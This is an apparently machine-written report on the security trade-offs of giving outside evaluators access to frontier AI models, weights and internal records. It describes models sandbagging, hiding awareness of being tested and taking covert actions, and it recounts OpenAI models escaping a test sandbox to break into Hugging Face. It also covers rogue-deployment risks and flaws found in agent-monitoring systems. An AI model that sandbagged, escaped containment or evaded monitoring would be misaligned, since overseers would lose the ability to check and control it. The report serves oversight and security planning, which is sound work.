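# Security risks of giving outside reviewers access to frontier AI material

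## Who the outside reviewers are and what they are shown

Outside reviewers of frontier AI are people who test a developer's models or check its safety claims without being its employees, using access that the public lacks. The developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their safety claims often rest on evidence that they keep secret, frequently for good reason. A transcript of a model explaining how to handle a dangerous pathogen could help someone do so, and a list of prompts that defeat a safety filter shows others how to defeat it. A developer that keeps such evidence to itself has to ask the public for trust, while one that shares it with reviewers risks their losing, leaking or misusing it.

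Most of these claims follow from a safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities a developer would consider dangerous, how it will look for them, and what protections it will add if it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes a two-stage process. The company first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training the model or to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

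The end product is a claim like the Forum's example, "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". Checking it requires the test questions and the model's answers. It probably also requires a version of the model that does not refuse, because an outsider may not be able to tell a refusal from ignorance.

### The kinds of reviewer

Non-profit evaluators are the best-known outside reviewers. METR measures what models can do on their own and looks for signs that they act against their developers' wishes. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It began as a non-profit, but its website now also advertises a product called Watcher. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds tools for examining model behaviour. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, but reviewers can have other ties to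 them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one lead investigator of an OpenAI incident is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small. Its size affects security as well as independence, because the same few people may see inside several rival companies.

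Some outside reviewers are commercial testers. Irregular, known until 2025 as Pattern Labs, runs hacking exercises in which OpenAI's models attack simulated targets. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Much commercial testing is what the Frontier Model Forum calls "supplementation", in which a developer borrows expertise or staff that it lacks. Hiring a tester to fill such a gap does not by itself mean that anyone has checked the developer's claims.

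Auditors examine the company more than the model. They check a developer's practices against a standard, or against what the developer has said it does, so they ask for documents, logs and interviews, whereas evaluators ask for access to the model. Few firms have done such audits for frontier AI so far.

The remaining reviewers are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this work from the company's side. Government testers can bring classified knowledge, such as knowledge about weapons, that a developer may have no lawful way to obtain.

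The American body appears under three names in the literature. Reports from 2024 call it the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST, the department's standards agency. In November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a Commerce Department division called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI and CAISSI are almost certainly the same body. At the end of September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) recounts. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), last revised on 30 September 2026, is the agency's old AI page under the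 new term. That the two are the same is an inference from these facts, but no other explanation looks plausible. The Associated Press also reported that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office, so a developer that shares material with the centre has reason to ask how widely it will circulate within government.

### What a thief would gain

Reviewers may see six kinds of material, and the harm from losing each is different.

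- Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the file can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, retrain it until it stops refusing, and carry on after the theft comes to light. The developer has no way to take it back.
- Use of an unsafeguarded model, or of one not yet released, gives a thief the model's help without the file. In Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the example is a malicious evaluator who wants help with a cyberattack and simply asks a version trained without harmlessness. The developer can close the account. It cannot recall the answers, and a rival could train a cheaper model on them, which is called distillation.
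- Training methods include data mixtures, the recipe for filtering them, and source code. A competitor who obtains them saves the cost of the experiments behind them. Some of this leaves in people's heads: Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several developers may pass on know-how without meaning to.
- Test results and known weaknesses show an attacker which prompts get past the safeguards and which topics a filter misses. They lose value as the developer repairs the faults, unless the repair is slow or the results themselves contain hazardous details.
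- Security plans say who can reach which systems and what sets off an alarm. They are worth little alone and a great deal to someone who is after the weights.
- Internal records are logs of what models did inside the company, incident reports and notes of conversations with staff. They may contain customers' data. What a thief gets here is mostly embarrassment for the company, or leverage over it.

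### Access levels

Developers and evaluators long lacked common terms for how much a reviewer sees. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access and matched them to the vague requirement of "appropriate" access in a European code of practice. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access for at least 20 business days. The reviewer sends the model inputs, reads its outputs, including its written reasoning, and learns some basic facts such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the topics left out of training. The reviewer also gets checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), versions without refusal training, and a switch that turns off the safety filters. As an example of access to model versions, OpenAI reported in a survey by the Future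 of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release.

AL2 is grey-box access. The reviewer can also read log-probabilities (how likely the model rated each possible next word), change how the model picks its words, train it further on data the reviewer chooses, and see how the filters respond. The developer also explains how it ran its own tests. As an example, Charnock and colleagues cite work in 2025 in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design, documented vulnerabilities and the scores the filters assigned.

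AL3 gives reviewers white-box access. They can see the model's activations, which are the values inside it as it processes a text, and its gradients, which show how its output would shift if its internal numbers changed. They can also retrain the model towards any objective and examine the filters separately. The developer shares its full internal test reports, the make-up of its training data and its rules for employees' access, and gives reviewers more than 20 business days. A reviewer could, for example, train a small detector on the activations to check whether the model is failing a test on purpose. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had tried giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model.

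The levels rank how much a reviewer learns rather than how dangerous the access is. Even AL1 includes a model without safeguards, the item on the list that a malicious user could use right away. It also includes the architecture of the filters, despite the label "minimal information". None of the three levels includes the weights file, although AL3 makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model from the data it returns. Charnock and colleagues judge that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that ordinary safeguards can handle the remaining risks. They base this on practice in other industries and do not estimate a probability.

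Reviewers have often had less access than even the first level requires. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the definition calls for 20 business days. How much access a given question needs, and whether access yields good evidence, is a separate problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns against treating access as evidence.

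### Attack surface, base risk and added exposure

An attack surface is every point where someone could obtain, alter or misuse protected material. A developer's attack surface includes employees' accounts, laptops, cloud storage, the connection through which customers use the model, and the employees themselves. A reviewer adds a new account, transcripts on another organisation's computers, and a few more people whom a spy could bribe or deceive.

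Counting these points does not give the size of the danger. For that one needs the base risk, the probability of a loss in a given period if no outside reviewer had access, and the added exposure, the increase in that probability caused by reviewer access. If the base risk is $p_0$ and the probability with reviewers is $p_1$, the added exposure is $p_1 - p_0$. In the simplest case the routes through reviewers succeed with probability $r$, independently of all other routes. Then

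$$p_1 = 1 - (1 - p_0)(1 - r), \qquad p_1 - p_0 = r(1 - p_0).$$

In a hypothetical example, if a developer already faces a 10% risk of theft each year, a 1% chance of theft through a reviewer adds 0.9 percentage points to the total. If the developer's risk is already 50%, the same reviewer adds only half a point, because in many of the cases where a thief succeeds through the reviewer, another thief would have succeeded anyway. A careless reviewer therefore adds the most risk at the developer that guards its material best.

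Treating employees and reviewers as independent routes for an attacker is a strong assumption. A flaw in a system they share could open both routes, which lowers the exposure that reviewers add. An attacker who finds the employees well guarded may turn to the reviewers instead, which raises it. The added risk also has to be calculated separately for each kind of material. A reviewer with no access to the weights can add almost nothing to the risk of losing them and still add a lot to the risk that a list of known weaknesses leaks.

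### What developers promised in 2026, and what they have given

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, as Apollo Research complained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Amodei named METR and the non-profit Redwood Research as examples, according to Сизов's *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Neither company would then tell TechCrunch which evaluators would come, when, or what they would see.

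Evaluators responded within days. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which cites similar calls from Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. The signatories asked for the access that a company gives its "highly privileged employees", including the same tools and physical spaces, with exceptions for customers' data. That is much more specific than "employee-level", since a company's employees do not all see the same things. Unless the evaluators' task is very broad, such access is also in tension with least privilege, the security rule that each person gets only the access a task requires.

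OpenAI announced its first arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, with four reviewers.

| Reviewer | What it examines | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, talks with researchers |
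| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Samples from that run's checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their raw reasoning, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
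| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through its own analysis software |

These arrangements do not fit neatly into the access levels. Transluce has roughly AL1 access to the models but sees the kind of internal transcripts that Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3. Goodfire is the only one of the four whose described work centres on a model's internals, white-box work that no outsider was doing in January. But its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says looks a lot like contract work.

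Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, and the evidence supports his criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than promised. The non-profit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level". OpenAI approves each embedded staff member, supplies the devices, and decides every request for further access. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.

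Several of these terms are ordinary security measures. Screening staff makes it harder to plant a spy, and company devices keep transcripts off a small non-profit's network. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that, in general, reviewers inside a company can see more while working under stronger security controls. But a developer that can veto people and requests can also use the veto to steer a review away from problems. Transluce has one useful protection against this, the right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

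OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, the Joint Commitment On Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump announced at the end of September. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, agreeing among other things to have external auditors check that their controls work. TechSpot noted that the commitment sets no penalty, appears to let companies pick their own evaluators, and does not require them to publish the findings. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the six companies accepted in early December: each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

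## Deciding what access a review question needs

The pledges of "employee-level" access fix how much reviewers will see before anyone has said what they are trying to find out. Least privilege runs the other way. Someone first settles the question, and the reviewer then gets what it takes to answer it. That comes to four steps:

1. Write down the claim to check, precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
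2. List the observations that would show it to be false.
3. For each observation, find the least revealing access that would let a reviewer make it.
4. If the developer refuses that access, record what remains unchecked.

Developers and evaluators both see outside review as a way to check developers' claims. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and wants them "fit-for-purpose", while Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design built on verifying or falsifying what developers claim. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives a worked example. It splits the worry that models might subvert their developers into four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, no model attempted it while working inside the company, and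 someone would notice a model reasoning about it. Each claim needs different evidence. To check the training claim, Apollo Research would look at checkpoints, reward signals, training data and the developer's response to warning signs, all of which would interest a competitor. Internal transcripts can settle whether a model attempted subversion at work without revealing the training recipe.

A claim also rests on assumptions, and *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and defend them. A safety test means little unless the developer has thought of the relevant threats, the test tasks fairly represent the real harm, and the testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many such assumptions, and would halt development where the justification is inadequate. The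 list is useful even to those who reject that remedy, because any of these assumptions could be false and a reviewer might need access to check it.

Recording refusals of access matters because readers tend to take silence on a question to mean that the company passed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as auditors in other fields do. A refusal for a good reason, such as customers' privacy, is not evidence against the company, but readers should still know about the gap it leaves. OpenAI has agreed that its embedded reviewers from Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

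### Four claims worked through

A single prompt that gets a dangerous answer from a public model disproves a developer's claim that the model refuses dangerous requests. To look for such a prompt, a reviewer needs little more than a customer's account, a promise that the company will not ban it, and a higher limit on the number of requests. The higher limit matters because a longer run of refusals is stronger evidence for the claim. If the model gives a dangerous answer on a share $q$ of attempts, the chance that it refuses $n$ independent attempts in a row is $(1-q)^n$. After $n$ straight refusals, a reviewer can therefore be 95% confident only that $q$ is below about $3/n$. Three thousand refusals put $q$ below about one in a thousand, but only for the kinds of prompt the reviewer thought of, and an attacker will search for others that work.

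Small changes in the wording of this claim change what access the reviewer needs. If the claim has to hold on the day of release, the reviewer needs the finished product before then. If it also covers the following month, someone has to keep testing, because a new filter threshold or a new tool can change what gets through. If customers may fine-tune the model, the reviewer should be able to do so too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites several experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

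None of this helps with the stronger claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability even with its safeguards off. That claim is refuted if the model does the dangerous task without safeguards. Black-box access at AL1 is enough to look for that, and the model's written reasoning helps show whether it tried and failed or held back. The developer can keep the model on its own computers throughout.

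A successful test shows that a model can perform a dangerous task, but a failed test doesn't show that it can't. The tester may have lacked skill or time, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a developer that misses sandbagging may add too few safeguards and release a model that gives real help with biological or cyber attacks. For a failure to be informative, the reviewer needs time most of all. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build new tests or re-run failed ones. The next most important need is permission to fine-tune the model, followed by access to its activations. How much access to give should depend on how far the model falls short of the threshold. There is good reason to give deeper access when it falls just short, but little when it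 fails at basic steps, unless weaker models can do those steps, which would itself be suspicious.

The third claim is that the company followed its own framework before release. It is false if the company skipped a required test or ran it after deciding to release, added no safeguard after a result crossed a threshold, or tested one version and released another. The reviewer can learn almost none of this by talking to the model. They need the test reports, the release checklist, the log of concerns that staff raised and the record of who decided what. They also need to interview staff, because staff may not work the way the policy describes. The reviewer can read the documents in the company's offices without taking copies.

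Companies can instead offer a signed assurance. In 2025 OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. The attestation exposed almost nothing, but METR had to take it on trust. A better check is to re-run a sample of the company's tests on a hosted model and compare the model's statistical signature with that of the released version. Brundage and colleagues give a sample verdict from such an audit, in which the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". METR did related work in October and November 2026, when it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

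The last claim is that the developer protects the weights as it says. That claim is false if an unauthorized account can reach them, if a copy sits somewhere the company did not mention (a customer's data centre, for example), if a huge outgoing transfer sets off no alarm, or if someone hired to break in succeeds. To check it, the reviewer needs the list of accounts, the access logs, interviews with security staff, a site visit and permission to attempt a break-in. A dummy file of the same size can stand in for the weights during the attempt. Having the real weights would not help the reviewer judge how well the company protects them, and it would create another copy that could be stolen.

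Testing the public product would not show a reviewer whether the developer's training systems and storage are secure. Brundage and colleagues describe how a company could have a well-built public interface in front of exposed ones, and they call the resulting mistake a "boundary mismatch". The records that would answer the question are the security plans a thief would want, so sharing them carries some risk even if the reviewer never gets the weights. The least revealing arrangement is for the reviewer to read them on site and leave the detailed findings with the developer. No arrangement checks whether the developer could withstand a state intelligence service, because a commercial tester's failure to break in is little evidence of that.

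Actual reviews mix these kinds of claim. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) deals with whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and judged that the agents plausibly had all three. Tests of a model can show what it can do and perhaps what it tends to attempt. Whether an attempt would succeed depends on the company's safeguards, which METR assessed using information from the companies and an exercise inside one of them.

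### What deeper access finds

How much access reviewers need has been disputed since at least 2021. That year Google, lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, said there would "always be better methods" than access to source code for verifying an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated. At the time, the known outside audits of leading closed models had used black-box access and a few documents such as model cards, the short summaries that developers publish with a model.

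They replied by matching each technique to the access it requires. With queries alone, a reviewer can run sets of test questions, write attacks by hand, or let a program search for prompts by trial and error. Output probabilities make the search more efficient, because the program can measure whether it is getting closer. With gradients, the program can calculate which change to the prompt would help most. Access to activations lets the reviewer alter the model's internal state or study what it represents. Copying the model's parameters is the only technique on their list that requires unrestricted possession of the model. Everything else can be done with what they call "de facto white-box" access, where the reviewer can run any analysis but cannot take the model file away.

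The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. This access complements the other kinds, and probing the model can't replace it, as the framework claim illustrates. The paper supports its case with argument and a review of other people's experiments. It does not include an experiment comparing how much two teams with different access found when working on the same model.

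Charnock and colleagues make a similar argument about false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that an evaluation misses. Part of the argument is statistical. If a model picks the right answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question with probability 0.2, a tester who can only sample answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / n}$ after $n$ tries, and needs 400 tries to bring it down to two percentage points. A tester with log-probabilities can read the probability from one query. The advantage shrinks for long answers, because a tester can't judge from a single probability whether a ten-page laboratory protocol would work.

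Charnock and colleagues' evidence on white-box access comes from open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. In those models, white-box access has been most useful for finding harmful behaviour, vulnerabilities and possible sandbagging. It is safe to infer that it would help with closed models too, because a reviewer with more tools can still use the simple ones, but nobody has measured how much more outsiders would catch. Charnock and colleagues leave the question of when an evaluator needs white-box access to later work.

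The best quantitative evidence concerns models that recognise tests. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, in which case a clean result means little. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, a policy piece from May 2026, describes an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, roughly secret departures from what its task allowed. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages elsewhere lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, probably because the two experiments used different sets of transcripts, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact sizes. Because the researchers changed the reasoning and measured the effect, this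 is stronger evidence than a correlation.

A model can also suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic looked for this in its Mythos Preview model with a tool that puts activations into words and with probes, which are small detectors built by comparing activations on contrasting sets of prompts. It found unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken awareness. Another method of translating activations into text showed signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model had never mentioned it. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and in Claude Opus 4.6.

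Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and always distorts black-box results, and that they should get access to activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect it. That goes a little beyond the evidence. Editing o3's reasoning took more than ordinary black-box access, but it did not require activations. The Anthropic findings did require them, but Anthropic's own staff made those findings, so they show that examining a model's internals reveals more, but not that outsiders would find what insiders missed. Probes can also raise false alarms, and there is no ground truth for what a model suspects but doesn't state. Apollo is also an evaluator, so it has an interest in evaluators getting more access.

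Still, its case is good for claims about deception or about an ability close to a threshold. A failed black-box test remains strong evidence of a problem, but a passed one is much weaker evidence of safety than it was two years ago. Apollo's rule of parity is also a sensible way to carry out the third step of the procedure. Under this rule, the outside evaluator should get access equivalent to what the developer used to support its claim, unless the developer can show that the evaluator does not need it.

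The Brookings warning that access is not evidence applies even to the deepest access, because reviewers may be unable to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days inside OpenAI investigating, which was too little time. According to GovAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

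### How much to take on trust

The same claim can need very different access depending on whether the reviewer must allow for the company lying. Brundage and colleagues built the AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, around this question, to grade how far one can rely on an auditor's conclusion about a company. The access levels AL1 to AL3 instead grade what a reviewer sees of a model. The two scales do not correspond level by level, because even AAL-1 includes the scores behind the model's choice of words, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access.

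| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, its reasoning, a switch for its filters; written statements and a few interviews | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data; decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Trouble in anything the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
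| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; records of computing use; any system, process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Training data, weights and deployment settings, open to inspection; tamper-evident logs; sites, at short notice | Methods of evasion unknown even to well-funded experts |

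The levels differ most in how much auditors trust the company's word. At AAL-1, they largely accept it. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors may examine any area of concern, and their pay must come from someone other than the company. AAL-4 is for audit readers who expect well-funded cheating, such as a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty. Access at this level includes inspecting the weights, which is different from taking a copy.

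For the framework claim, a sample of the company's decision records will catch the missing test if the company is careless but honest. If it might forge the records, the auditor needs logs that nobody can alter, an account of all computing use to reveal models the company left out, and unannounced interviews. So before choosing access, whoever commissions the review should decide how much dishonesty the review has to withstand. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and higher levels cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that if heavy investment began soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and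 AAL-4 in late 2027.

### The problem nobody asked about

The weakness of the four steps is the list of claims, because a reviewer who may look only at what the listed questions require cannot find a problem that nobody listed. Brundage and colleagues call the result an abstraction error, a finding that is right about the part examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, the flagship product may be well controlled while an internal research model with wider permissions is not. The assembled system may also fail even if each component passes its own test. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

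Reviewers given more freedom to explore have found new vulnerabilities. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and discovered weaknesses that the company had not known about, at least one of them very hard to spot from outside. An employee each from METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and METR reported novel vulnerabilities there too. In both cases, the reviewers had a broad question, whether the monitoring worked, and could pursue it anywhere within that system. The two exercises therefore support generous access within the subject under review, but provide little support for unrestricted access to the rest of the company.

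On-site access helps reviewers but worries security staff. GovAI notes that reviewers on site may overhear conversations, glimpse systems outside their scope, and hear from employees things that those employees would not put in writing or tell their managers. Developers are right to treat this as a leak of information, but it may also give reviewers the best leads of their visit. Permission settings cannot remove the security risk without also removing this benefit.

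The usual answer is staged access, where the reviewer starts with little and gets more when a finding justifies it. This already happens informally. During the six days at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood staff asked how the company had put its datasets together and requested a fuller set of transcripts. To make staged access dependable, Brundage and colleagues want the contract to specify in advance when access may expand, shrink or end, and to provide for quick independent mediation of disputes. GovAI recommends that the developer grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse and tells the evaluator what that reason is. GovAI would also start reviewers with more access, equal to that of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers.

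Starting with limited access can work only if the first stage covers a broad range of material, because the reviewer needs findings to justify further access. That stage could include an inventory of every model in use (including internal ones), a list of past incidents, and a sample of logs that the reviewer picks at random. If a reviewer checking the framework claim finds a model on the inventory that appears in no test report, that justifies reading the model's records and, if the records are thin, testing the model. It does not justify examining the model's activations or anyone else's files. The extra access can end once the company has explained or fixed the gap.

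Staging takes time, and a review of less than a week is too short for a second stage. Staging also relies on the company being honest in the first stage. If the company leaves a model off the inventory, the reviewer has nothing to follow up, and at AAL-2 the auditor may never learn that the model exists. Catching the omission requires the authority to look anywhere, which auditors have only at AAL-3, and that authority also makes them a much more valuable target for thieves.

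## Tracing the ways reviewer access can expose material

A thief could target any reviewer who sees nonpublic material, not just those with the most access. The reviewer's laptop, files and work connection are also targets. Material can get out by six main routes. For each one, a developer wants to know what someone could obtain, what they would need, and how to tell afterwards that it had happened.

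Losses also differ by cause. In espionage, an outsider such as a foreign intelligence service or a rival company sets out to get the material, and tends to leave an unexplained login or transfer. In an insider leak, someone with legitimate access deliberately hands over or misuses the material, which can look like ordinary work in the logs. An accidental disclosure involves no intent to harm and leaves a file in the wrong place, where it may sit until someone happens to look.

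### The reviewer as a person

When a review ends, nobody can take back what the reviewers remember. That includes test results, release dates, the existence of unreleased models and how the company trains them. The weights are far too large to memorise.

Someone who wants this knowledge first has to find out who the reviewers are, which is often easy because many evaluators publish under their own names. That person can then bribe, threaten or deceive a reviewer, or break into the reviewer's laptop or phone and monitor what the reviewer reads and writes.

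An attacker needs to do even less when a reviewer is careless. METR (2026), describing its confidentiality rules in February, warned staff about poorly soundproofed rooms and about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. The subtlest slip on its list is a truthful denial. An evaluator who says "no" when asked about two companies and then declines to comment on a third has effectively confirmed the third. METR trains new staff for this with mock questioning.

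A login from an unfamiliar device may reveal that a laptop has been compromised, but a bribed reviewer who passes on only what their job lets them read leaves nothing unusual in the logs. The developer may learn of the loss from a newspaper, a rival's product or a suspiciously well-informed bet. It then has to work out who leaked the information, and the possible sources include its own employees.

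### Copies outside the developer's systems

Testing a model on long tasks produces large numbers of transcripts, which reviewers often store and score on their own computers. METR (2026), in an August account of two security incidents, sorts the material it holds into four classes, from least to most sensitive. The first is what it has already published. The second is unpublished results on public models and credentials for using those models. The third is the outputs of private models, reasoning that developers hide from customers, and credentials for models that are unreleased or lack safeguards. The fourth is information about architecture, training, release dates and internal incidents.

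An attacker can steal such a copy without getting past the developer's defences, by breaking into the reviewer's storage or finding a folder that someone left open. Ordinary mistakes can also expose material. METR meant one of its databases to hold only second-class material, but some third-class outputs ended up in it, behind a public web tool with a bug. METR believes that no outsider accessed them.

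Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner notices a theft only if the storage system records who reads what. METR's confidence that nobody stole the sensitive transcripts rests partly on such records. Attackers had probed the faulty tool, but to get the transcripts they would have had to find the bug, pick out the right files and download them without triggering any error messages. METR calls that highly unlikely, and it probably is. But the logs belonged to METR, so the developers whose outputs were at risk had to rely largely on what METR and its security consultants told them.

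Reviewers' copies can also be stolen after the review ends. Unless the reviewer deletes the transcripts from a spring test, someone could steal them in the autumn and learn about any weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed.

### Remote connections and credentials

When a reviewer works remotely, their program usually sends each request with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account. The developer's servers accept requests from anyone who has the key, so a thief can do whatever the reviewer's account could do. A stolen key to a public model lets the thief run up a bill, but a key to an unreleased model without safeguards also gives them help that no customer can get. If the account returns log-probabilities, the thief can use them to infer details such as the width of the model's internal layers, a risk that Charnock and colleagues note for grey-box access. In all these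 cases, the weights file stays with the developer.

An attacker can get a key by tricking staff into logging in on a fake page, by trying passwords stolen elsewhere, or by searching the web for badly built applications that expose their keys. A reviewer may well lose a key through the last method to a criminal who has no interest in AI evaluation.

Request counts, which both the developer and the reviewer can check, are a poor way to detect theft of a reviewer's key. A thief used one of METR's keys, which gave access only to public models, for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR's staff were used to huge volumes and strange error messages from their own evaluations, and the developer had donated the credits, so no growing bill alerted anyone. The content of the requests doesn't help much either, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can plan a cyberattack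 sends much the same prompts as a criminal who wants to carry one out.

There is one sign that needs no interpretation, and that is a login after the review has ended.

### Inspection sites and visits

Having reviewers work in the developer's offices on the developer's computers removes most of the outside copies and credentials, but it brings outsiders into the building. For documents too sensitive to send, the developer can set up what Brundage and colleagues call a clean room, an isolated physical or digital space where people can study material with less risk that it gets out. However, a clean room also puts the documents a thief would most want in one place.

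Visitors also see whiteboards, screens and how guards check badges. METR includes calendar entries in its list of slips because room-booking displays show their titles to anyone walking past. Anyone who sees a team of evaluators arrive in the lobby may also infer that a release is near.

An attacker needs a way in on site, such as a recruited reviewer, an impostor using a real reviewer's name, or a tampered device that an innocent visitor plugs in. Door records can reveal a badge used at the wrong door, and network logs can reveal an unknown machine. Neither can record what a visitor saw through a glass wall, so the developer has to rely on the memory of whoever escorted them.

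The chance of a spy joining a review team probably adds little to the espionage risk when visits are short and escorted. An intelligence service that can place an agent there could try to place one among the employees, who stay for years and see more. This argument weakens as reviewers come to resemble employees, as Apollo Research's embedded staff will at OpenAI.

### Notes, reports and published findings

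A developer cannot close this route entirely without losing the benefit of verification, because others learn nothing from a review they are not allowed to read. The more dangerous material is in the working papers, which contain the exact prompt that got past a filter, the topics the filter misses, and the step at which the model failed to make a weapon. An attacker needs only one draft from a mailbox or shared folder to get these details.

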